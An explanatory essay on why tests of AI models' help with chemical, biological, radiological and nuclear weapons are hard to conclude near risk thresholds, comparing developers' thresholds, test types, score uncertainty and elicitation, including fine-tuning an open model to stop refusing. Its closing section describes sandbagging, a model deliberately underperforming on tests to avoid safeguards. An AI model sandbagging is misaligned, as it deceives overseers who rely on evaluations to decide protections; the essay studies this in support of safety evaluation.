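# Why tests of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are hard to conclude near risk thresholds

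## What the tests are meant to decide

Before releasing large AI models, companies test whether they could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon able to cause mass casualties. Since 2023 the leading developers have published policies that tie the results to safeguards. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, known as a capability threshold, the developer has to protect it more strongly against misuse and theft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls these "if-then" commitments. For a while it was easy to tell whether a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that its models had so far been safe to release because of their own limitations.

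A month later Anthropic could not say the same of its newest model. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a system card is a developer's public account of how it tested a model), the company wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the CBRN threshold, and that it could not rule out that further testing would show it had. It released Opus 4 under the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did reach firm conclusions where a model was not close to a threshold. It found that Sonnet 4 was below the CBRN threshold and that both models were below the next one up.

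Anthropic explained at the time that its policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. An unclear result was therefore enough to require the safeguards. To rule them out, the tests had to show that a model was well below the threshold, which is harder than showing only that it was below.

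### Uplift

These policies are based on uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. A model that repeats a line from a chemistry textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Anthropic therefore aimed its safeguards at help that is "additive to what is already possible without large language models", and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up.

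Uplift is a comparison, so a claim about it must specify who gets the help, what goal it serves, which tools it is compared with, and how large the gain is. Changing any of these can put the same model on the other side of a threshold. An experienced virologist may learn nothing from a model that helps a first-year student a great deal. Someone who has only the search engines of 2021 gains more from a new model than someone who already uses last year's model.

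Developers are least specific about how much help a model must give to cross a threshold. Anthropic refers to a model that can "significantly help" people, and OpenAI to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (counterfactual meaning relative to what the person could have done without the model). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objected that OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, a ten-thousandfold difference. Other companies' policies have similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and the paper found thresholds that relied on words like "severe"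 without any measurable condition.

### The thresholds side by side

Most of the policies set two thresholds. The lower one covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. The higher one covers help to experts or state programmes, or help towards novel weapons. The table below breaks down four developers' wording by the four parts of uplift. Anthropic's wording comes from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and OpenAI's from its April 2025 framework. Google DeepMind's comes from its September 2025 framework, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Meta's comes from the company's own summary in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model for writing code.

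| Threshold | Who gets help | Towards what | Compared with | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower: CB-1, "non-novel" weapons (formerly CBRN-3) | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | To "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Tools of 2023, in the Opus 4 card; no baseline in the 2026 entry | "significantly help" |
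| Anthropic, higher: CB-2, "novel" weapons (formerly CBRN-4) | "a well-resourced team" | Novel chemical or biological weapons, with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19 | "the best AI models as of 2023" | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, lower: High (in a category formerly named CBRN) | "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | To "create known biological or chemical threats" | "tools available in 2021" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
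| OpenAI, higher: Critical (in a category formerly named CBRN) | An expert, or nobody: the model does the work itself | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or a regulated or novel biological threat made "without human intervention" | No baseline in the entry | "enable", or do the whole job |
| Google DeepMind, lower: CBRN uplift level 1 (no higher level published) | "low to medium resourced actors" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No baseline in the entry | "uplift" |
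| Meta, lower: CB1 | Low- and moderate-skill actors | Spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons | Other open models, in the 2026 tests | No amount in the summary |
| Meta, higher: CB2 | High-skill actors | Spread of high-impact biological weapons | Other open models, in the 2026 tests | No amount in the summary |

(Meta's CB1 and Anthropic's CB-1 are separate thresholds, despite the labels.)

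The entries look alike at the lower level, and Anterola and colleagues think a common standard is more feasible there than at the higher level. They also warn that the agreement is only in the wording. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI describe the people a model might help by their training, while Google DeepMind describes them by their resources. A rich group with a few science graduates fits Anthropic's description but may fall outside Google DeepMind's.

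The thresholds also differ in the harm they cover. OpenAI's High threshold covers help in creating a known threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it. Taken literally, these definitions mean that a model that could help a novice create a threat but not deploy it would meet only OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory figure for catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues report that California's law on frontier AI sets its minimum at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over a billion dollars in damage. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by expected harm in the world, which nobody can read directly from a model's test score. Anterola and colleagues observe that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks without yet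 triggering Google DeepMind's. The two companies' biological thresholds differ in much the same way.

An older baseline makes the measured uplift larger because the person in the comparison has weaker tools. OpenAI's baseline year, 2021, is before the public had chatbots of the present kind, but Anthropic's is not. Meta used a moving baseline, comparing its code model with three capable open models from itself and other developers. The model scored at or below their level, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, but it is less reassuring over a long series, since each model can add little risk to the one before while the whole series adds a great deal. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

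Developers also revise their thresholds. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for help to "moderately resourced state programs", as Anthropic (2026) records in its version history. By April 2026 this threshold concerned significant help towards weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. That month, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "many models already" gave significant help of that kind if the threshold was read literally, but that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. In the same card Anthropic found even its lower threshold too loosely specified to judge with confidence whether a model passes it. In May it rewrote the threshold for state programs. The new version raises the bar for help, since the model must stand in for a scarce specialist, but lowers the bar for harm to weapons comparable to COVID-19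 in their consequences. OpenAI's wording may also change, as the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Rule-out and rule-in tests

A threshold defined in words needs a test that can place a model above or below it. Anthropic sorts its tests into two kinds, rule-out and rule-in. A dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails is below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder, and passing it would show that the model has crossed the threshold.

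An eyesight check can rule out a driver without further tests, because someone who cannot read a number plate at the required distance should not drive. Passing the check does not show that a person can drive well. Similarly, if making a weapon takes certain knowledge and a model lacks it, the model cannot supply it to anyone. If the model has the knowledge, testing for it still does not show whether the many other requirements for making the weapon are met.

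An example with invented figures shows how such a test becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that dangerous models pass the easy test 95% of the time, and that harmless ones pass it 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the probability of danger from 10% to under 1%, and a pass raises it to about 35%. Now suppose harmless models get better at general biology and pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the probability only from 10% to about 10.5%. A failure would still lower it to about 5%, but only about one model in ten would fail.

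The natural next step after a model passes the easy tests is to give it harder ones. Passing a harder test would be good evidence that the model is dangerous, but failing is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because a dangerous model could also fail a test that hard. The results are therefore inconclusive for a model that passes every easy test but does not clearly pass any hard one. Developers also have fewer of the harder tests, known as rule-in tests. Most of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 were the easier rule-out kind, and the company describes rule-in tests as much harder and more complex to carry out because they typically involve trials with people.

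For the lower threshold, Anthropic left a deliberate gap between ruling a model out and ruling it in on two long virology tasks, which it developed with outside biosecurity specialists. A score under 50% rules the model out, a score over 80% rules it in, and anything between calls for more evaluation. Over five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second, while Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. By these cut-offs, Sonnet 4 needed more evaluation on both tasks, and Opus 4 was ruled in on the first but not the second. Anthropic nevertheless judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold and did not declare Opus 4 to be above it. Its judgement of the other evidence decided both cases.

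Anthropic could still rule out with confidence that Opus 4 had reached the higher threshold. The model could not consistently complete a set of short computational biology tasks, even after Anthropic had given it specialised tools and worked at length to get the best out of it, and outside experts thought it unlikely to help specialists much with novel weapons. This argument depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Without it, a low score would have reflected the testers' methods rather than the model's limits.

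### Why every test uses a stand-in

The direct way to test whether a model helps a novice make and use a weapon would be to have a novice try it with the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so every result comes from a proxy, a safe task that replaces the dangerous one. Proxies include written questions, planning exercises, interviews in which experts probe the model, and laboratory work with harmless materials. Meta has private tests that use stand-ins for harmful agents.

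Every proxy leaves out part of the real work, and even one that covers nearly all of it could miss the bottleneck that stops people in practice. Anthropic describes weapons work as demanding in knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often subject to one or more bottlenecks. It writes that trials on paper are substantially weaker proxies for real scenarios, which also depend on access to materials, persistence, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Most of the experts it surveyed thought tacit knowledge was important, and some thought its importance as a barrier was overstated. Anthropic said it was not sure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

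When a proxy is easier than the real task, as answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out, it weakens rule-in tests more than rule-out tests. A model that fails the proxy will also fail the real task, provided the real task needs the same knowledge, but a pass is only weak evidence that the model can do the real task. A rule-in test needs a proxy that is about as hard as the real task and hard in the same places, and no one can check that without an experiment that nobody can run. This is probably the most fundamental reason why developers find it easier to show that a weak model lacks a dangerous capability than to show that a strong model has one.

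Secrecy makes the proxies harder to judge from outside. Anthropic leaves some of its CBRN cut-offs and results out of the public card because they are sensitive, though it gives its outside testing partners the full assessment. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Four domains, mostly one kind of test

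The term CBRN covers four kinds of weapon, but the public evidence is overwhelmingly about biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Opus 4 because it gave priority to biology, where it sees the largest possible consequences, such as pandemics. It based its view of chemical risk on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, both government bodies. It also ran no internal nuclear or radiological tests. It left those to the National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency within the US Department of Energy that has been its formal partner since February 2024. To protect sensitive nuclear information, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

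In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to building safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but said it would prioritize biological tests and use them as the indicators for the whole category. Biology scores can therefore determine whether a chemical threshold counts as reached, although they are already only a proxy for biological risk. The company's first framework, the 2023 beta, had grouped all four domains together. The 2025 version moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, with no High or Critical level. Any response to a worrying finding in those two domains would involve the US government, partly because classified information is difficult to handle.

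The 2026 documents show the same tilt. Neither weapons threshold in Anthropic's current policy mentions radiological or nuclear weapons, and the new labels, CB-1 and CB-2, drop the R and N. According to Anterola and colleagues, the April 2026 card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 presents its biological and cyber tests as evidence for ruling out the Critical level. Meta's May 2026 chapter on "Chemical & Biological" evaluation assesses two areas of ability, both in biology, and chemistry appears by name only in one public question set. OpenAI (2026) does cover CBRN risks in a separate governance document, which it wrote to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

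Biology has priority for sound reasons. A disease can spread beyond the place of an attack, and governments hold the knowledge needed to test whether AI helps with nuclear weapons. But a good result in biology is weak evidence about chemistry, where the materials and skills differ, and no evidence about nuclear weapons.

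## Tests of the model alone

Much of the published evidence comes from tests without human subjects. A developer gives the model questions or tasks, scores the output, and compares the score with a cutoff it has set. These tests are easy enough to repeat that Anthropic ran its tests on several versions of Opus 4 saved at different points in training. The main forms are multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, and long tasks on a computer.

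Software marks multiple-choice tests against an answer key. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that automatically marked questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A model that cannot pick the right answer from a list is unlikely to supply that knowledge to a user, but a high score shows only that the model can recognise the answer. Scores also depend on the marking rules. On a private question set about laboratory work, Meta's code model scored 69.5% on questions with one right option, but 28.7% on those where it had to find several.

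In tests with open questions, the model writes an answer instead of choosing from options, and experts usually grade it against a list of what a good answer must contain. A poor result suggests that the model cannot produce the knowledge by itself, and producing it is closer to what a user would need than picking the correct option. But grading is slow, and two experts may grade the same answer differently.

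The long tasks require the model to work through many steps using search, databases and analysis programs. Anthropic uses them because its main concern is help through a long process rather than help with single facts. A model that fails these tasks cannot do the computer work unaided, but it might still help someone who can correct its mistakes. None of the three forms of test includes such a person or any physical work, so none measures uplift directly.

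### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. It measures how well a model can troubleshoot virology laboratory work, including problems that require tacit knowledge. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Review, editing and trials with non-experts reduced these to 322, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material and aimed for questions that a web search would not answer.

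*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1%, although they had internet access and answered only questions in their own sub-areas. The strict marking probably explains part of this low score. In the version Anthropic uses, each question contains several statements, and the model scores only if it selects every correct one and no incorrect one. If a virologist judged each statement correctly three times in four, with independent errors, they would get only about 24% of five-statement questions right.

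Models passed the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) early. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. The top score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold between models released in late 2022 and those released in April 2025. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it outscored every expert who had taken the VCT.

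| Model or group | VCT score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, average | 22.1% | SecureBio, 2025 |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio, 2025 |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | SecureBio, April 2026 |
| Meta Code World Model | 23.8% (text only) | Meta, May 2026 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | 40.7% (text only) | Meta, May 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
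| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | Anthropic, July 2026 |

These scores are not strictly comparable. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported the highest score from any of the versions it tested, while SecureBio averaged at least ten runs of a single version of GPT-5.5.

Anthropic had used the average expert score on the Virology Capabilities Test as its rule-out line, but by May 2025 both Claude 4 models scored above it. So did Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had released without the stronger safeguards. Anthropic declared the test saturated. It also released Sonnet 4 without the stronger safeguards, so a score above the line was evidently not enough to require them.

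Ho and Berg, writing a month later, still listed the VCT as the only one of three common tests that was not largely saturated. They disagreed with Anthropic mostly because they considered how close models were to a perfect score, while Anthropic considered whether models had outscored the experts. A test on which models score 45% to 59% can still rank them, but it can no longer show that any of them is safe.

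Raising the cutoff to, say, 70% would not have helped. Virologists average 22.1%, so a model could be as useful as a virologist and still score far below 70%.

High scores still carry some information. Ho and Berg thought that beating experts on such a difficult and practical test made it more credible that a model could help amateurs, though they were sceptical of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice test.

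### When tests of the same model disagree

Anthropic's tests of the two Claude 4 models show how much results can vary with the form of test. Besides the VCT, Anthropic used four parts of LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of biology research skills from the research organisation FutureHouse. These parts cover reading figures, understanding laboratory protocols, working with DNA sequences and planning cloning work. Anthropic also gave the models the two long virology tasks and 33 open questions about biological weapons written by staff of the consulting firm Deloitte.

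| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three | Approaching human level |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons-knowledge questions | Expert level or better on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

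Opus 4 was past the line on the VCT and one long task, in the middle zone on the other long task, short on LAB-Bench, and far short on the knowledge questions. If every test measured an ability that a dangerous model must have, one reliable failure would be enough to show that a model wasn't dangerous, whatever its other scores. Neither of Opus 4's failures was strong enough to show this. Anthropic considered the knowledge questions unreliable because of the human grading, and the LAB-Bench shortfall came from reading figures, which a user could do without the model.

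The long virology tasks come closest to the real concern, since the model has to complete every sub-task accurately. Anthropic developed them with SecureBio, Deloitte and the consultancy Signature Science. The percentages for the two tasks are not quite comparable, because Anthropic took the best of five attempts on one and measured success within five attempts on the other. Three of the four Claude 4 results fell in the middle zone. The zone's width reduces the risk of reading too much into a small difference, but it also leaves many results inconclusive. In this case, the other tests did not settle the question either.

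Later scores also cast doubt on the upper line. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 80.2% and 87.2% on the two tasks, passing the old rule-in line on both. By then, Anthropic described scores above 80% as "notable" but no longer as ruling a model in, so they were only suggestive evidence. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having passed the lower threshold, but only as a conservative choice.

### Four weaknesses in the scores

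Saturation affects many biology tests besides the VCT. A chart in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* showed scores rising on every test, with many close to saturated. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a large set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, is among the easiest. OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on it against an expert baseline of 60%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Even Meta's fairly small code model scored 78.1% on the biology questions. Ho and Berg thought many of the items resembled science quiz questions, perhaps because the designers wanted a tool for making models forget hazardous knowledge, not a measure of laboratory skill.

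Leaked answers also raise scores, because a model may have seen them in training or may find them in the literature during the test. Anthropic noticed this in some computational biology tasks that it used for the higher threshold. The tasks were meant to measure reasoning and tool use, but models got very high scores by recalling published results or searching for them. Leaks matter less when a test is used to rule out a capability, because a model that scores low even with access to the answers has still failed. Models stayed clearly below the rule-out line on four of the six tasks. But a high score on a leaked test is weak evidence that a model could solve a problem with no published solution.

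Graders also introduce errors. Anthropic set the threshold for its 33 knowledge questions using answers collected in 2024 from people with three levels of training, and outside experts then graded the models' answers by hand. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7 each beat the expert baseline on 18 questions, while Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat it on 17. The scores showed no progress in the newer models and no difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4 when they questioned the models at length.

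Some of this could be chance. Even with perfect grading, a score of 17 out of 33 has a sampling error of about six questions either way, which is easily enough to hide a real difference between two models. Sampling error alone would not explain why Opus 4 fell short of 27, but harsh or inconsistent grading might, which is why Anthropic called the results highly variable.

The fourth weakness is that the cut-off scores are based on human scores or round percentages, and no one has measured how a score relates to a person's chance of making a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty for a SecureBio test of creative biology, which it also used for the higher threshold. A model that did badly would probably be unable to help with creative weapons work, but Anthropic could not say what score should count as a pass. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to get about 10%, and Opus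 4 averaged 45%. Anthropic therefore compared Opus 4 with its previous model, and warned that models could cross an important threshold unnoticed through a series of small improvements.

Outsiders can judge for themselves where to set a threshold on the public question sets. But Ho and Berg found that most descriptions of the private tests gave so little detail that readers had to trust the developers' conclusions.

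### Two uncertainties in one error bar

Developers often report a margin of error beside a score, and it is easy to misread. Meta (2026) explained that its margins reflect both the limited number of questions in the test and the variation in a model's answers when it repeats the test. Meta calculated the margins with a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the average changes.

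A simple model shows why the two need separating. For a test with n questions, each asked k times, the variance of the average score is roughly

B/n + W/(n × k)

where B is the variation between questions in how likely the model is to answer correctly, and W is the variation between its answers to the same question. More runs make only the W part smaller. To reduce the B part, somebody has to write more questions.

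Two hypothetical models could both average 50% on 100 questions over ten runs. The first answers the same 50 questions correctly every time, so its score never changes between runs, but a different set of 100 questions could easily have given 40% or 60%. The second has an even chance of answering each question correctly. Its ten-run average is accurate to within about three percentage points, and new questions of the same kind would hardly change it. The models also pose different risks, because only the first has dependable knowledge, which covers half the subject.

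On the 101 text-only VCT questions, Meta's code model scored 23.8%, plus or minus 6.2 points, a range of 17.6% to 30.0% that includes the expert average. The margin combines variation between runs with uncertainty from the choice of questions, and it does not show which is larger. Meta could easily settle the comparison by rerunning the test if most of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs, but would need more questions from virologists if most of it comes from the choice of questions. Meta also gave the expert average a margin of plus or minus 0.0, which treats the human score as exact even though it too comes from a sample of people and questions.

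SecureBio scored GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. The full test has 322 questions, and at a score near 50% the choice of questions alone can shift the score by up to about 5.5 points either way. SecureBio's margin therefore almost certainly covers only the variation between runs. It shows how precisely SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 on these questions, which helps when ranking models that took the same test. The uncertainty about the model's performance in virology generally is probably much larger.

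### The newer tests

SecureBio has built several successors to the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers standard laboratory methods, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens that experts consider a high misuse concern, and World Class Bio has 96 open questions on knowledge held by only a handful of specialists. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%, 64.7% and 53.2% on them, respectively. It outscored every expert on all three, except one who had answered only two World Class Bio questions, so a threshold set at the expert average could not rule the model out on any of the tests.

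The new tests still separate weak models from strong ones. On the pathogen test, Meta's code model scored 31.2% and gpt-oss-120b scored 48.1%. The ranking of the strongest models is less clear, partly because some refuse to answer questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. When SecureBio counts only the answered questions, both models score higher than GPT-5.5. But the questions a model answers may be easier than the ones it refuses. World Class Bio has a similar problem. Three earlier OpenAI models refused about 16% of its questions and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest.

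Tests with software tools have not fully solved this. On ABC-Bench, a set of three computer-based biology tasks, GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert but did not beat the best scores of other leading models. On ABLE, a set of nine tasks using specialised biology software, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts.

Anthropic's newer tests for the higher threshold, built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, use unpublished data to prevent leaks. In one, a model has two hours to analyse measurements of RNA sequences, predict how other sequences will perform, and design better ones. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 leading people in the field in the United States. Opus 5's average score was above their 75th percentile on both prediction and design. Anthropic added two measures because it found that they distinguished recent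 models better than the original ones, but it kept the original measures for the comparison with people.

These tests placed Opus 5 clearly ahead of Opus 4.8, and level with or slightly ahead of Mythos 5. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in biology. Part of its evidence was a small experiment in which a model planned a protein-design project alone, with 24 hours and a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 failed to do so in both of its runs, and Anthropic observed that Opus 5 tended to get lost in checking its own work. Three runs are weak evidence, but Opus 5 also scored slightly below Mythos 5 on all but one measure in a longer version of the RNA test, which gave models 24 hours and let them study earlier graded attempts.

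## Getting the model's full ability to show

A low score on a dangerous-capability test can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain, scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and it beat OpenAI's approximate expert baseline of 20%. A score of 40% is harder to diagnose than a zero caused by refusals, because wrong answers look much the same whether the model lacked the knowledge or needed a better prompt, another tool or more time.

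Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. This matters more the closer the model is to the risk threshold. Suppose evaluators treat a score under 50% as ruling out dangerous capability, and better tools would add ten points to a model's score. A model that scored 15% would still be well under 50% with the tools, but one that scored 45% would exceed it.

Real gains can be larger than ten points. Anthropic more than doubled the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 on one automated test of AI research skills by replacing its standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps) with an experimental one. On a separate test of sabotage, the company said it had limited confidence in the result because it had drawn out so little of the model's ability.

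### The usual methods

Developers train their public models to decline dangerous requests, so the first step in testing is to make a helpful-only version without that training. Anthropic still did this for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. For Claude Opus 4, it tested several helpful-only and several ordinary snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training. Some snapshots did better on CBRN tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so the company gave its decision-makers the scores of all of them.

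Using the highest score from any snapshot is cautious, but it tends to overstate the model's ability because the highest score is partly luck. If five snapshots are equally capable and each score has a random error of about three points, the highest of the five will on average be about three and a half points too high. This hardly matters when even the highest score is far below a rule-out line, but it matters more if a developer wants to show that a model has crossed a line.

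Anthropic reads failed attempts, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt to address it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it also showed Opus 4 ten worked examples. It gives models search and research tools for knowledge tests, and specialised biology software for the long computer tasks. In most tests it turns on extended thinking, which has the model reason for longer before it answers.

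Developers do not use every method on every test. Anthropic ran the LAB-Bench biology questions on Claude Opus 4 without search or biology software, and the model fell well short of people at reading figures. Six months later, Anthropic let Opus 4.5 crop the figures to look at one part at a time. It scored 69%, still below the human level. Opus 4.5 was a newer model, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the cropping tool.

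Testers can also let a model try a task many times, or train it further on the kind of work in the test. Repeated attempts are easy to run, but testers then have to decide which attempt to count. Further training can draw out more ability than a prompt can, but it takes data, computing power and time.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Further training matters especially for open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b, because the developer cannot withdraw them or add safeguards after release. Testing only the public version would measure how often it refuses, which an attacker with the weights could change. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to estimate how capable a determined attacker could make the model.

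OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They used OpenAI's in-house methods to train one copy of the model further in biology, with a web browser, and another in cybersecurity. They compared the biology copy with three open-weight models from other developers and with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, the lower of its two risk thresholds.

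The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company released the model after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training.

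The comparison favoured gpt-oss-120b, since o3 had its refusals removed but did not get the extra biology training. It is therefore good evidence that gpt-oss-120b was not much more capable than o3. The evidence that gpt-oss-120b was below High is weaker, because it depends on how well OpenAI had tested o3. The margin below the threshold may also have been small, as OpenAI had begun to treat another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology the month before. Wallace and colleagues warned that their results were noisy and that they might not have reached the model's maximum ability.

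The three other open-weight models did not get the extra training either, so the study probably understates what an attacker could already do with them. The added risk from releasing gpt-oss-120b would then be smaller than it appears from the scores.

### One good answer in thirty

Giving a model repeated attempts can change its score as much as any other method. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, but its score rose to 0.81 when Anthropic took thirty answers to each question and counted only the best. With the same change, Sonnet 4 went from 0.37 to 0.74.

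To see why the gap is so wide, suppose each answer is simply right or wrong, and the model has a chance p of getting a question right on each attempt. The chance of at least one right answer in thirty is

1 − (1 − p)^30

If p is 5%, this comes to 79%, so best-of-thirty scoring gives most of the credit for a question that the model gets wrong nineteen times out of twenty. The two scores also show that the model's ability varies from question to question. If it had a 45% chance on every question, it would almost certainly answer each one correctly at least once in thirty attempts, and its best-of-thirty score would be close to 1.

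Anthropic preferred the average because the answers are hard to verify. Someone with thirty different answers who can't tell which is right is no better off than someone with one. In support of this, Wallace and colleagues found that taking a model's most common answer over many runs did not improve its score on a set of multiple-choice biology questions.

The argument fails when the user can check the answers. If each attempt has probability p of being right, a person who can recognise a right answer needs 1/p attempts on average to get one, which is twenty when p is 5%. Whether that is practical depends on how much time and effort each check takes. Checking is easy in the hacking exercises that Wallace and colleagues used, because success is obvious. They estimated that 367 attempts would bring their model to 75% on the professional-level set. Checking a biological design could take far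 longer.

Novices probably can't check answers to questions like these. But the creative biology questions are a proxy for the higher threshold, which at the time covered help to state programmes. State programmes have specialists and laboratories, so the relevant figure for them is between 0.45 and 0.81, and it is closer to 0.81 the more easily they can check answers.

On the long virology tasks, which belong to the lower threshold, Anthropic gave credit for success within five attempts. It was therefore more generous with repeated attempts where the users in question are less able to check the results. This probably changed no decision, because Anthropic treated the creative biology test as weak evidence and published both of its scores. Both scores are also well above the 14% that Anthropic, in its reporting on Opus 4.5, said biology PhDs later scored on some of the questions.

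### When the safety-trained model scores higher

On the first of the long virology tasks, Anthropic found that the final versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which had safety training, scored higher than the helpful-only versions. One would expect the helpful-only versions to do at least as well, since they have the same knowledge and are less likely to withhold it.

Anthropic reported this without explaining it. The final models may have gained skill from later training, or the process that removes refusals may have damaged other abilities. Chance could also have played a part. Whatever the cause, a helpful-only score is not a reliable upper limit, so a developer that tests only the helpful-only version could underestimate the model it releases.

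Evaluators can easily run automated tests on both versions and use the higher score, as Anthropic does. This is harder with slower tests. Expert interviews and trials with people take so long that, for Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It argued that this snapshot was equivalent to the released model because the two did equally well on automated tests. This is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker when those tests are nearly saturated.

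Helpful-only models also sometimes refuse. The two latest helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4.5 often refused one biology test, while earlier ones refused under 10% of the time. Anthropic noticed this only because it went back to look for refusals. It did not consider them a major problem, because the earlier snapshots were about as capable on other biology tests and the refused test was not decisive for the higher threshold.

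### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluators can see when a model refuses, but they may not notice when it answers worse than it is able to. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. A model might do this, for example, to avoid the safeguards that a high score would bring. To underperform only on tests, it has to recognise that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model with this ability may still do its best on a test.

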